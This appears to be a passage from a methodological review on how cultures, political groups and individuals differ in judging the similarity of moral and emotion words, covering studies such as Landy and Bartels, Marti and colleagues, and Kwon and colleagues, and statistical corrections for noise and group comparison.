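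Much of that layout comes from the contrast between moral values and others. The list includes loyalty, honesty and forgiveness alongside wealth, pleasure and preserving one's public image, and people unsurprisingly keep the two groups apart. How people arrange the moral words relative to one another is harder to determine, and the fit to the whole circle provides little evidence about it.

### The UK and Brazil

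The UK and Brazil fit Schwartz's model almost equally well, at 0.89 and 0.92 in Study 2 and 0.73 and 0.72 in Study 5. These fits don't show that Britons and Brazilians understand values alike, because the two countries' maps could differ from the model in different ways. Coelho and colleagues reported no direct comparison between the two countries.

Simple geometry shows how much this leaves open. If two maps fit the same target at a and b, their fit to each other can be as low as

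ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The lowest possible fit between the UK and Brazil is 0.64 using the Study 2 figures, so the two maps must be at least moderately alike, but only 0.05 using the Study 5 figures. The true value is probably much higher than 0.05, since both samples are likely to depart from the model in some of the same ways, but the published fits don't establish this. The data are public, so other researchers could compare the two countries' maps directly.

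Study 5 gives some idea of where the countries differed. Participants placed each value on two nine-point scales, one from self-enhancement to self-transcendence and the other from openness to conservation. The average British rating fell on the wrong side of the relevant scale for eight of the 57 values, and the average Brazilian rating did so for nine. Both groups misplaced inner harmony, meaning in life, a sense of belonging and privacy. Only the British misplaced wisdom, mature love, true friendship and a spiritual life. Only the Brazilians misplaced politeness, humility, health, self-respect and returning favours. The other 44 values fell on the expected side in both countries.

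The differences over politeness and humility matter for moral vocabulary. Brazilians may have connected them with openness because they see politeness as a personal quality, while the British see it as a rule. However, a small shift can move a value across the middle of a scale, and Coelho and colleagues warn that their samples are too small to support firm conclusions about particular values.

The samples also differed in more than nationality. In Study 5, the British participants were psychology students, 90 per cent of them women, with an average age of 20. The Brazilians came from the general population, had an average age of 27, and were almost evenly divided by sex. Study 2 had a similar but smaller imbalance. Any difference between the countries could be partly a difference between students and other adults.

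The instructions may also have hidden differences. In Study 2, participants read a short definition of each value type, for example that universalism means understanding, tolerance and protecting the welfare of all people and of nature. In Study 5, participants first read a summary of Schwartz's theory. This helped people do the task, but it also gave Britons and Brazilians the intended meanings of the words. A study looking for cultural differences in meaning would have to leave the definitions out.

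### Democrats and Republicans

The clearest evidence that Democrats and Republicans arrange words differently comes from research around the 2016 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 324 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nearly equal numbers leaned towards each party. Participants sorted 50 political words into up to ten groups, put words with similar meanings close together within each group, then put similar groups next to each other. The researchers joined the groups into a single line, so the distance between any two words was a whole number from 1 to 49.

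They then tried to predict each person's party from the distances between one word and the other 49, using a decision tree, a program that finds a series of yes-or-no rules. One rule might be that a person who puts "police" fewer than 20 places from "women" is more likely to be a Republican. The researchers built a tree from 323 participants, used it to predict the party of the one left out, and repeated this for everyone, so that no tree was tested on a person it had learned from. Distances from "police" gave the right party for 269 of the 324 participants, or 83 per cent, compared with about half for random guessing.

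That figure is probably too high. For each word, the researchers tried trees of up to ten levels, chose the depth that scored best on the test, and reported that same score. "Police" also had the best score of the 50 words. The figure is therefore the highest of as many as 500 results, and the highest of so many is usually partly due to luck. Choosing the word and the depth on one set of people and testing them on another would give a fairer estimate.

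Luck can't explain most of the result, though. If all 500 trees had been guessing independently, the best would have been right about 58 per cent of the time, far below 83 per cent. The claim that 43 of the 50 words predicted party better than chance is less secure. The researchers counted a word as successful if predictions based on it were right more than about 54 per cent of the time, and the best of ten independent guessing trees would reach roughly that level on average. Trees of different depths built from the same answers are not independent, so picking the best one raises accuracy by less than this, but it may still be why some words only just passed.

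A program can identify someone's party with 83 per cent accuracy from a few distances that differ reliably, even if Democrats and Republicans agree about nearly all the others. The accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two groups' arrangements are very different overall. To measure the overall difference, researchers would need to correlate the parties' average matrices, but the study reports only how well it could classify people. It also left out independents, whose arrangements might have fallen between those of the two parties.

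The researchers chose nouns that candidates of both parties often used in debates, such as border, military, education and family. Few of these are moral terms, so we can learn little about moral vocabulary from them. And although the instructions asked about meaning, attitudes may have influenced the answers. Someone who admires the police might put the word closer to "security" than someone who distrusts them would, even though both would define "police" the same way. Party differences over such a word may therefore reflect approval more than meaning.

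Altunyan and Edelman, in *Exploring the Cognitive Diversity of Political Concepts*, looked at differences in moral outlook and personality instead of party. They asked 476 Americans about freedom, authority and justice, pairing each with three related ideas from a list by ChatGPT. Participants rated how important one idea was to the other, as in "How important is free speech to freedom?", on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated whether the first idea opposed, was neutral toward or promoted the second, on a scale from 1 to 3. Neither question measures similarity, since free speech can be essential to freedom, or promote it, without meaning nearly the same thing. Participants also never compared freedom, authority and justice with each other, so their answers can't form a similarity matrix.

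Some results do suggest that what people value affects how they understand a concept. People who considered deference more relevant to right and wrong rated hierarchy as more important to authority. But people who scored high on the personality trait openness to experience gave higher importance ratings to all nine pairs, which may reflect a habit of giving high ratings rather than nine separate differences in understanding. Altunyan and Edelman also grouped participants by their answers. Adding the concept ratings to the moral questions raised the number of groups only from two to three, which Altunyan and Edelman describe as a limited contribution. They also cite Marti and colleagues, who found that people differed more in judging political figures than in judging animals.

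### The dispute over purity

Researchers who ask people to judge how similar purity is to other moral words assume that people have a reasonably definite idea of what purity covers. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that even researchers who study purity lack such an idea. They found nine understandings of purity in 158 articles from 1990 to 2019. The most common involved disgust (137 articles), avoiding disease (129) and chastity or sexual taboos (124). Others included keeping to the natural order, respecting God and controlling oneself. On average, articles used three or four of these to define purity, and 116 articles defined it in one way but measured it at least partly in another.

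Gray and colleagues also report a study, run by three of the four members of their team, in which American participants rated how similar pairs of moral violations were. The violations were short scenarios that psychologists typically use to represent harm, loyalty and purity. Pairs of purity violations had an average similarity of 2.27, compared with 2.76 for pairs of harm violations and 2.89 for pairs of loyalty violations. In a second study, participants rated how well each scenario fitted a definition of its category. Purity scenarios averaged 0.55, loyalty scenarios 1.17 and harm scenarios 1.91.

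These results support the claim that purity is the loosest of the three categories, at least as psychologists have represented it, but the evidence is limited. Many of the 189,900 ratings in the first comparison came from the same people judging the same scenarios, so they provide much less information than that many independent ratings would. There were also few loyalty scenarios. In *Purity is still a problem* (2023), DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff listed the study as still in preparation.

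Psychologists chose the scenarios, so if they picked odd examples of impurity, such as selling one's soul or eating rotten meat, low similarity among them may reflect those choices more than the public's idea of purity. Purity violations could also differ widely from one another and still form a category separate from harm. Testing this would require checking whether two purity violations are more alike than a purity violation and a harm violation, which the averages within each category can't show.

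Moral foundations theory explains the variety by proposing that humans evolved an aversion to poisons and disease that later extended to symbolic threats such as sacrilege and unnatural acts. On this view, rotten meat and a desecrated Bible can belong together because people react to both through the same mechanism. Atari and colleagues accordingly kept purity as one foundation when they revised the questionnaire.

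If the same mechanism produces our reactions to threats to the body and threats to the soul, those reactions should be similar. Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, four studies with American internet users. They separated violations that endanger health, such as eating putrid food, from ones that don't, such as selling one's soul. Participants rated their emotions, how immoral each act was and how far it tainted the person's soul, rather than how similar the acts were. They rated the violations that don't endanger health as more "disgusting", less "gross" and more tainting than the ones that do. They also rated harm to other people higher than the purity violations on both disgust and taint, even though many psychologists treat both as signs of impurity.

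Most participants also considered the purity violations only slightly immoral, if at all. Kollareth and colleagues used a scale from moral to immoral with a marked neutral point, because a scale that starts at "not immoral" can make neutral acts look slightly wrong. Their results are evidence against a single characteristic reaction to impurity. They don't show where people would place the word among other moral words, since people can react differently to two things and still see them as examples of the same idea.

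For cross-cultural research, the most interesting part of the dispute is how purity relates to harm. DiMaggio and colleagues argue that people condemn impure acts because they believe the acts cause harm indirectly. They describe Brahmins in India, studied by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who believe that eating the wrong food after a death delays the dead person's reincarnation. Someone with this belief might judge purity and harm to be similar, while an American who thinks of purity as a private matter might judge them to be different. The two could disagree in this way even if they valued purity equally. This prediction would be worth testing with similarity judgments, but none of the purity studies here collected them from more than one culture.

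### How people group moral violations

Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, studied the boundaries between moral categories by asking Americans to predict behaviour, such as how likely someone who jumped a queue would be to drive past an injured man without helping. The idea is that people expect someone who does one kind of wrong to do similar kinds, just as they expect robins to share more hidden traits with sparrows than with geese. In the first study, 372 participants each judged 64 pairs of acts, drawn from violations of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty), everyday rudeness and acts with no moral significance.

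The researchers measured how related each pair was by averaging the comparisons in both directions, for example from queue-jumping to neglect and from neglect to queue-jumping. The table gives part of their matrix, in percentages.

| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60 | 52 | 56 | 52 | 37 |
| Fairness | | 63 | 57 | 55 | 35 |
| Authority | | | 68 | 55 | 38 |
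| Loyalty | | | | 61 | 35 |
| Purity | | | | | 36 |

Care, fairness, authority and loyalty violations formed one group, along with rudeness, which Landy and Bartels call "propriety". Purity and liberty violations stood apart from this group and from each other. This differs from the division in moral foundations theory, which puts care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and purity in another. Fairness was slightly more similar to loyalty (55) than to care (52), although people's endorsement of fairness correlates more strongly with their endorsement of care. Landy and Bartels don't think these results refute moral foundations theory, because the theory concerns what people value, not how they organise concepts.

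The purity figures partly support both sides of the dispute. Purity is far from the other four categories, which suggests that it is distinct. But one purity violation was no better a guide to another (36) than to a violation of authority (38), which suggests that purity violations are not a coherent group. The low numbers may simply mean that people consider such acts rare. In preliminary ratings, purity violations were rated the least common of the six kinds.

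A later study with 367 people tried to remove the effect of rarity by measuring how much learning that someone had done one act raised the expected likelihood of another, compared with a baseline with no information about the person. The "propriety" grouping still did better on average than the division into individualizing and binding foundations, but much of its advantage came from liberty. Only one of the eight comparisons that placed purity against care or fairness showed a statistically significant difference. The distance between purity and the other foundations is therefore less certain than the first matrix suggests.

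Landy and Bartels also tested whether people's age, sex, ethnicity, education and political views were related to how well their answers fitted one grouping or the other. Across their studies, three of 40 such tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. This is a reason to doubt that liberals and conservatives group wrongs in radically different ways. But each test reduced a person's answers to one number, so it could easily have missed a disagreement about a particular pair, such as authority and care. The participants were all American, and Landy and Bartels note that purity might be closer to propriety in cultures where purity rules are part of everyday life.

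Their measure also reflects more than similarity. People may expect a thief to lie because they think dishonest people do both, or because thieves need to lie to avoid getting caught. Only the first reason has much to do with how alike stealing and lying are.

### Alike in what respect?

Asking people how similar two words are leaves open in what respect to compare them. Loyalty resembles authority because both hold groups together, and it resembles honesty because both are qualities of a good friend. Participants who can give only one number must choose one of these respects or compromise between them, usually without telling the researcher how they decided.

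Two groups can therefore give different answers even if they understand the words in the same way. For example, soldiers might rate loyalty and authority as very similar because they are thinking of what keeps a unit together, while nurses might rate them as quite different because they are thinking of what they owe a friend. Each group might agree with the other if it heard the reason. The same can happen with two individuals, or with one person on two occasions.

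Coelho and colleagues give an example of this from their own results. Some people may place pleasure near self-enhancement because they regard it as personal, while others place it near self-transcendence because they think of enjoying things together. Similarly, a doctor might connect wealth with helping others because the job provides both. A related cause may explain why the sorting study produced a single division between social and personal values instead of a two-dimensional map. Having to make piles can encourage people to look for one broad distinction.

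Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying the respect in which people should compare the words. For instance, they could ask how similar two values are in the behaviour they require, or in the people who usually display them. Landy and Bartels did something like this by asking only what one act implied about another. But the researcher then decides which aspect of meaning counts, and cultures may differ in which aspect people find most natural. Asking for open judgments first and reasons afterwards would preserve that information, though it would take longer.

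### Good words and bad words

When a list mixes words for bad things, such as harm, with words for things that are usually good, such as loyalty, people may notice this contrast first. In the set loyalty, purity, harm and fairness, people might judge harm the least similar to the others merely because it is the only vice. Replacing harm with care would change the similarity ratings considerably, even though the two words belong to the same moral foundation.

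Two groups' similarity ratings can correlate strongly even if the groups agree only that two good words, or two bad words, are more alike than a good word and a bad one. In an invented example, three good words (care, loyalty and purity) and three bad ones (cruelty, betrayal and filth) make 15 pairs, six that join words of the same kind and nine that join a good word to a bad one. Both groups rate every same-kind pair as more similar than every mixed pair, but their rankings within those two sets are unrelated. Spearman's correlation between their ratings would still be about 0.72. Even if the rankings within each set were exact opposites, it would be 0.45.

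A language model could benefit in the same way. If it only distinguished good words from bad ones, it would give all same-kind pairs one similarity score and all mixed pairs another. Its Spearman correlation with either group would be 0.85. The model could not distinguish loyalty from purity, even though its high score would suggest a close match to human moral concepts.

The studies above mostly avoid mixing words for good things with words for bad things. Schwartz's values are all things people might want, and the scenarios about harm, loyalty and purity all describe violations. Landy and Bartels also worried that people would group acts by how bad they were, so they tested 244 descriptions on 1,267 people. They then chose violations whose average wrongness ratings were almost the same for every moral foundation, between 5.20 and 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 9.

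Matching words in this way is harder when groups disagree about what is good. If conservatives see authority as a virtue and liberals distrust it, conservatives may place it near fairness and liberals near cruelty. The matrices would then differ because the groups value authority differently, even if both meant the same thing by the word. Researchers could check this by having each group rate how good or bad every word is, then removing the effect of those ratings from that group's matrix, much as Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness from word embeddings. Any remaining difference would be better evidence that the groups mean different things.

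## Separating group differences from individual differences and noise

Two groups' similarity matrices never match perfectly, even when both groups understand the words in the same way. Suppose British and Brazilian matrices for the same moral words correlate at 0.55. The two countries may arrange the words differently. But people may also disagree so much within each country that two samples of Britons would match no better, or participants may have answered so carelessly that they would not match their own answers if asked again. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how much people differ from others in their group and how consistently each person answers.

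### Asking every question twice

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured both individual differences and noise by repeating its questions. The study recruited 1,799 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged animals and half judged US politicians. Each participant got one target from a list of ten, such as finch or Joe Biden, and chose which of two others on the list was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The other nine items make 36 pairs, and participants saw each pair twice. About 90 people judged each target.

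When participants answered the same question twice, they gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same idea of a finch and differed only through occasional slips, two people would also agree about 88 per cent of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged only 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent.

The agreement figures are hard to interpret. When a question has two options, two people picked at random agree half the time if the group is evenly split, and more often if it is not. Average agreement between pairs therefore can't be much below 50 per cent, so a figure of 33 per cent must come from some other calculation. The main analysis does not depend on these figures, because it used each person's whole pattern of answers.

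### How the clustering works

The aim of that analysis was to estimate how many distinct patterns of answers people had for each target. Marti and colleagues used a "Chinese restaurant process", a statistical model that sorts people into clusters without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. (The name comes from an analogy with customers choosing tables.) It works as follows:

1. Put everyone who judged a target into a single cluster.
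2. Take one person out. Give each existing cluster a weight equal to its number of members times the probability of this person's 36 answers given the members' answers. Give a new, empty cluster a weight of 1 times the probability of the answers if each were a coin toss.
3. Place the person in one of these clusters at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
4. Do the same for everyone else, then repeat the whole pass hundreds of times. Discard the early passes and count how often each number of clusters occurs in the rest.

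The probability of an answer depends on how many members of the cluster gave it. If a members chose the first option and b chose the second, the probability that a new member chooses the first is

(a + α) / (a + b + 2α)

where α represents how inconsistent people are. The researchers set α to 0.16, which makes two members of the same cluster agree with probability 0.88, the rate at which participants agreed with themselves.

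These settings determine how much two people must disagree to count as having different concepts. For two people considered on their own, each answer they share multiplies the odds that they share a concept by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.76, and each answer they don't share multiplies them by 0.12/0.5, or about 0.24. They are more likely than not to share a concept only if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions. Two people with "different concepts" of a finch may therefore agree about most comparisons.

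Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The lower figures for animals are less striking than they look, because under the model's starting assumptions, the expected number of clusters among 90 people is about five and the chance of just one is only 1 in 90. But if everyone had shared one pattern, 36 answers from each person would easily have been enough to overcome those assumptions. The results were also similar when the researchers gave every possible clustering equal weight.

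Cluster counts are also a poor measure of how common each concept is, since many clusters may contain only one or two people. A better measure is the chance that two random people fall into the same cluster, which is the sum of the clusters' squared shares. This chance was 13 to 33 per cent for politicians and about 14 to 70 per cent for animals. Three equal clusters would give 33 per cent. At 70 per cent, the largest cluster must contain at least 70 per cent of people, so most people share a concept of that animal. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people one meets will have a different concept from one's own, which fits the politicians much better than it fits all the animals.

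To estimate how many concepts exist beyond their sample, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. If 90 people formed 12 clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 16. The researchers' refined version gave up to about 50 concepts for a single word. Such high numbers are fragile. A participant who answered carelessly is likely to end up alone in a cluster, and the formula counts that as a sign of more undiscovered concepts.

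For every question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two-thirds, whether almost nobody agreed or as many as 80 per cent did, and guessed higher only for the most popular answers. Overall, the rank correlation between guessed and actual agreement was 0.45. People who argue about a word may therefore not realise that they mean different things by it.

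### How far the result extends to moral words

A second experiment gave similar results with a different task, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as "Is a finch smart?" Participants gave the same answer on 86 per cent of repeated questions. The analysis found 6 to 11 clusters per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and that Donald Trump is rich, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. Some of this disagreement may be about what "graceful" and "interesting" mean, and some may reflect how much people like seals or Trump.

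Neither experiment included moral words. Politicians are closer to moral words than animals are, because people have strong feelings about politicians, but they are particular people rather than abstract ideas like loyalty. All the participants were in the United States, so the results don't show how much judgments vary between countries. The clustering used only people's answers, not their politics, so the clusters may not correspond to political groups.

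The number of clusters also depends on the assumed level of noise. If self-consistency were 80 per cent instead of 88, two people would need to agree on only 24 of the 36 questions to belong to the same cluster, and the model would tend to find fewer clusters. Participants answered each question twice within one session, when they could still remember their first answer, so 88 per cent may overstate how stable their views are. A retest a week or more later would measure this better. However, Marti and colleagues point out that asking more questions could reveal differences that their 36 comparisons missed.

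The meanings of abstract words may well vary more between people than those of animal names do. *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues) cites a 2021 study by Wang and Bi, which found that people disagree greatly about what words mean, particularly abstract ones such as "relationship". *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) reports that when people rated possible meanings of "pressure", 35 per cent favoured physical ones, such as a force pushing on an object, while the rest favoured social ones, such as manipulating someone's actions. "Purity" could divide people in the same way, with some thinking of clean water and others of a clean conscience.

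Some disagreement comes from people's general habits of comparison rather than their understanding of a particular word. Duan and Lupyan asked 80 people whether, for instance, a train is more similar to a motorcycle (the same kind of thing) or to a platform (found in the same place). People who preferred the same kind of thing for objects also tended to do so for animals, with a correlation of 0.33. This modest correlation means that two people can differ on many words for a single reason. In another of their experiments, pairs of people with different habits did worse at a communication task, so the habits seem to matter outside rating tasks too.

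People may also disagree because an item is ambiguous to everyone. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from conceptual diversity, in which people give the same word different meanings. Each person should be unsure and inconsistent about an ambiguous item, whereas people with different concepts can each be confident. To separate the two, the researchers had 253 participants adjust cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, then had 684 others rate the faces.

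Raters disagreed more about the ambiguous faces when judging whether a face was positive or negative overall, but more about the clearly happy faces when judging how happy a face was. Ambiguity can't explain the second result. For moral words, repeating the questions can help separate ambiguity from individual differences. If someone says on Monday that loyalty is closer to authority and on Friday that it is closer to honesty, the comparison is probably ambiguous. If two people disagree but each gives the same answer on both days, they probably do have different ideas of loyalty.

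### Finding what people share

Clustering treats people as belonging to separate types, but psychologists have long had other ways to describe individual differences in similarity judgments. In 1963 Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick warned that a map based on average judgments might not resemble the map of any participant. Their method finds groups of people whose judgments rise and fall together across the pairs of words, then draws a separate map for each group's "point of view".

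INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling, instead assumes that everyone shares one map but gives its dimensions different weights. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced it in 1970. The distance between words i and j for person k is

d(i, j, k) = √( Σ w(k, r) × (x(i, r) − x(j, r))² )

where x(i, r) is the position of word i on dimension r, and w(k, r) is how much weight person k gives to that dimension. The sum runs over all the dimensions. A computer program finds the positions and weights that best reproduce everyone's judgments.

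This formula can represent the soldiers and nurses who judge loyalty differently because they have different situations in mind. Suppose the first dimension is how much a quality holds a group together and the second is how much it matters in a friend. Loyalty is at (4, 3), authority at (4, 0) and honesty at (0, 3).

| Person | Weight on group | Weight on friendship | Loyalty to authority | Loyalty to honesty |
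|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Nurse | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The soldier finds loyalty closer to authority and the nurse finds it closer to honesty, although both place the three words at the same points on the shared map. If two political camps differed only in this way, their average weights would differ but one map would fit them both. But if conservatives had an idea of loyalty that liberals lacked, no set of weights would make the shared map fit both camps well. INDSCAL needs a nearly complete matrix from each person, however, so it can't use data from studies in which each participant judges only a few pairs.

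The cultural consensus model, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney developed with Susan Weller and William Batchelder in the 1980s, tests whether a group has a single set of shared answers. It assumes that each person knows a proportion D of those answers and guesses the rest. On questions with L options, the chance that persons i and j agree is then

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Two people who each know 80 per cent of the answers to two-option questions, and guess the rest, should agree 82 per cent of the time. Researchers use the agreement between every pair of people to estimate D, the share of answers each person knows. If there is only one set of answers, a single factor should explain most of the agreement. A common rule of thumb is that this factor should be at least three times as large as the next one. If liberals and conservatives had separate sets of answers, people would agree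 with their own side more than their D values predict, and a second factor would divide the two sides.

For moral words, D measures only how close a person's judgments are to those the group shares, not whether they are right, since there may be no right answer. A person might have a low D because they answered carelessly or because they hold an unusual but firm view of purity, and only repeating questions can distinguish the two.

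### Emotion words in English and Japanese

Romney, Moore and Rusch (1997), in *Cultural universals*, later measured how much of the variation in similarity judgments lies between cultures. They had English and Japanese speakers judge the similarity of 15 emotion terms, such as anger, envy and happy, in their own language. Some of the Japanese participants were bilingual. The researchers compared a single model for both languages with a separate model for each.

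The position of word i on the map of person k in group c has three parts:

x = m(i) + g(i, c) + p(i, c, k)

The first part, m, is the word's position on the shared map. The second, g, is how far the group departs from that position, and the third, p, is how far the person departs from the group. A single shared model uses only m. If adding g explains much more of the variation, the cultures differ substantially.

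Romney and colleagues found that the shared model explained most of the variation and that separate models added little, although some differences between the languages were robust. The main dimensions ran from unpleasant to pleasant and from passive to active, according to *Is an Emotion the Same by Any Other Name?*, an account by the US National Science Foundation, which funded the research. English speakers placed "shame" further towards the unpleasant end than Japanese speakers placed its counterpart *hazukashii*, and "anxious" and "bored" also differed noticeably. *The universality of the semantic structure of emotion terms* (Moore 1999), a follow-up that added Chinese speakers, also reports small but statistically significant differences between the languages.

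A difference between groups can be clearly real yet small compared with the variation among individuals. As an invented example, suppose that English speakers on average place "shame" at −1.2 on the pleasantness dimension and Japanese speakers place its counterpart at −0.8. Each average is 0.2 from the midpoint of −1.0, so the variance between groups is 0.04. If individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the variance within groups is 0.16, and only a fifth of the total variance is between groups. Yet with 100 people in each group, the gap of 0.4 between the averages would be about seven times its standard error, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

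Studying bilingual participants lets researchers change the language without changing the people. Moore reports that both the Chinese and the Japanese bilinguals answered differently in English than in their first language, and NSF describes the bilinguals' maps as lying between those of the two languages. So part of the difference between groups seems to come from the words themselves, and not only from the kinds of people who speak each language.

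Moral words might show less agreement than emotion words. Much of what English and Japanese speakers shared was the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which a list of virtues would lack. The participants in that comparison were also college students, whose similar age and education may have made the two cultures look more alike. The same three-part analysis would work for moral words, but researchers would have to repeat the questions to separate the stable personal views in p from noise.

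### Correcting a correlation for noise

When a study has only a matrix for each group, researchers can still estimate how much noise has lowered the correlation between them. They need the reliability of each matrix, R, which is the share of its variation that would remain if they repeated the study with new people from the same group. The estimated true correlation is

r(true) = r(observed) / √(R₁ × R₂)

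If two groups' matrices have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, noise would limit their correlation to about √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.69, even if the groups arranged the words identically. Dividing an observed correlation by this limit, called the noise ceiling, corrects for the noise. An observed correlation of 0.69 would correct to about 1, which gives no sign of a difference between the groups. An observed correlation of 0.55 would correct to 0.55/√0.48, or about 0.79, which suggests that the groups arrange the words differently.

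To estimate reliability, researchers can randomly split a group in two, average the answers in each half and correlate the two resulting similarity matrices. Each half has only half the participants, so this correlation, h, is lower than the reliability of the full group's average, which is about 2h/(1 + h). If the halves correlate at 0.43, the full group's average has a reliability of about 0.60.

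Splitting the group in this way counts individual differences as noise, so a group whose members have different views of purity can have low reliability even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Individual differences should count as noise when comparing the averages of two populations, since another sample would contain different individuals. Retesting the same people would count only their inconsistency as noise. For comparing group averages, retest reliability is therefore too high to use in the formula, and it would make the groups look more different than they are.

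The corrected correlation is accurate only if the reliability estimates are. If the second group's reliability were actually 0.45, the corrected correlation in the example would be 0.92, and at about 0.38 it would reach 1. Estimates from small samples can be that far off, and corrected values sometimes exceed 1. The formula was derived for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations. Recruiting more people helps more than correcting afterwards. Tripling the number of participants would raise a reliability of 0.60 to about 0.82.

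The correction also cannot remove errors that everyone in a group shares. If a translation makes "purity" sound like a word for hygiene, it will affect every participant who reads it, and the resulting matrix may still be highly reliable.

Correcting for noise would matter in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, where Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips had 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers rate the similarity of pairs from a list of 57 emotion concepts. The two groups' similarity matrices had a rank correlation of 0.72, which the researchers describe as 48 per cent unshared variance. That figure is 1 − 0.72², with no correction for noise. Each participant rated only 30 or 60 of the 1,596 pairs, so each pair's average comes from about 16 ratings in English and 14 in Korean. If both matrices had a reliability of 0.85, the corrected correlation would be about 0.85 and the unshared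 variance would fall to 28 per cent.

Noise may also have affected which pairs seemed to differ most between the two languages. Korean speakers gave moderate ratings to dissimilar pairs, such as happiness and regret, that English speakers rated very low. They also gave lower ratings than English speakers to similar pairs, such as guilt and shame. Korean speakers could have a different view of these emotions, but the same pattern could also arise if they avoided the ends of the scale or if more of them answered at random, since random answers pull averages towards the middle.

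### Shuffling the group labels

The corrected correlation estimates how large a group difference is, but not how easily it could have arisen by chance. Researchers can test that by permuting the group labels. They pool all the participants, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, average each group's answers into a similarity matrix, and correlate the two matrices. Repeating this thousands of times shows what correlations to expect when group membership makes no difference.

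Suppose the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' judgments is 0.55, the shuffled groups correlate at 0.66 on average, and only 12 of 10,000 shuffles give 0.55 or less. The p-value is (12 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or about 0.001. The shuffled groups contain the same people as the real ones, with the same individual differences and noise, so these alone are unlikely to explain the lower correlation between the real groups.

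A permutation test for group differences should shuffle people, not words. Kwon and colleagues ran 10,000 permutations to test whether the similarity structures of their two groups were related at all. The structures clearly were related, but this doesn't show whether the groups differ, because two matrices can easily match better than chance even when the groups behind them are distinct.

A low p-value does not show that politics or culture caused the difference. When samples are as mismatched as the British students and the Brazilian public in the study of values, the difference could reflect age or education instead. Researchers can reduce this problem by swapping group labels only between people of similar age and education. This works only if the groups overlap in age and education, which is a reason to recruit matched samples.

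### False differences in how well a model fits

Unequal noise can make a language model seem closer to one group than to another. Suppose that a model's true correlation with both groups is 0.70, but the groups' averages have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.60. If the model's own matrix has no noise, the expected scores are

- 0.70 × √0.95 = 0.68 for the first group
- 0.70 × √0.60 = 0.54 for the second group

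The model appears biased towards the first group although it fits both equally well. Dividing each score by the square root of that group's reliability recovers 0.70 for both groups. Alternatively, researchers could use fewer people from the better-measured group until the reliabilities match. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the calculation must also include the reliability of the matrix built from them. Unequal reliability between groups matters because English-speaking participants are usually the easiest to recruit in large numbers.

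Kwon and colleagues found a gap of this kind with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old. They prompted each model in both languages and correlated its ratings with the two groups' ratings.

| Model and prompt language | English speakers | Korean speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
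| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.14 |

Noisier Korean data could explain some of the gap, but the ratios suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. If both groups had the same true structure and differed only in noise, the noise would lower every model's Korean score by the same proportion, so the ratio between a model's two scores would be about the same in every case. Instead, prompting in Korean lowered both models' match with English speakers and raised their match with Korean speakers. The two sets of human judgments therefore probably differ in structure, but the size of the difference is unknown without the reliabilities, and some of it may come from the translated words. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) studies a separate question, whether a model's answers vary as much as those of different people do.

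## Evidence from translation, word associations and text

Few studies have asked people in different countries or parties to judge how similar the same moral words are, but other evidence shows how people connect words. Bilingual dictionaries record which words count as equivalent, free-association tests record what a word brings to mind, and large collections of text show which words people use together. These sources cover dozens of languages and millions of writers, but they are less direct than similarity judgments because two words can come up together without being close in meaning.

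### Moral words without exact translations

Studies that compare languages need lists of corresponding words, but moral words often have no exact match. Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, translated an English list of 324 words and word stems that researchers use to count moral language in texts. They expanded the stems into full words and looked them up in an online dictionary, which gave 2,044 possible Japanese translations. They kept the more common ones and checked that those translated back into the English words. The finished lists differ greatly in length.

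| Foundation | Words for virtues | Words for vices |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 51 | 93 |
| Fairness | 42 | 33 |
| Loyalty | 98 | 43 |
| Authority | 129 | 53 |
| Purity | 89 | 87 |

Matsuo and colleagues suggest that the long lists of loyalty and authority virtues reflect the importance of group harmony and hierarchy in Japan. But the length of a list also depends on how many English words the foundation started with and how many common translations each had. The counts are therefore weak evidence about what Japanese people value, and they don't measure which words seem alike.

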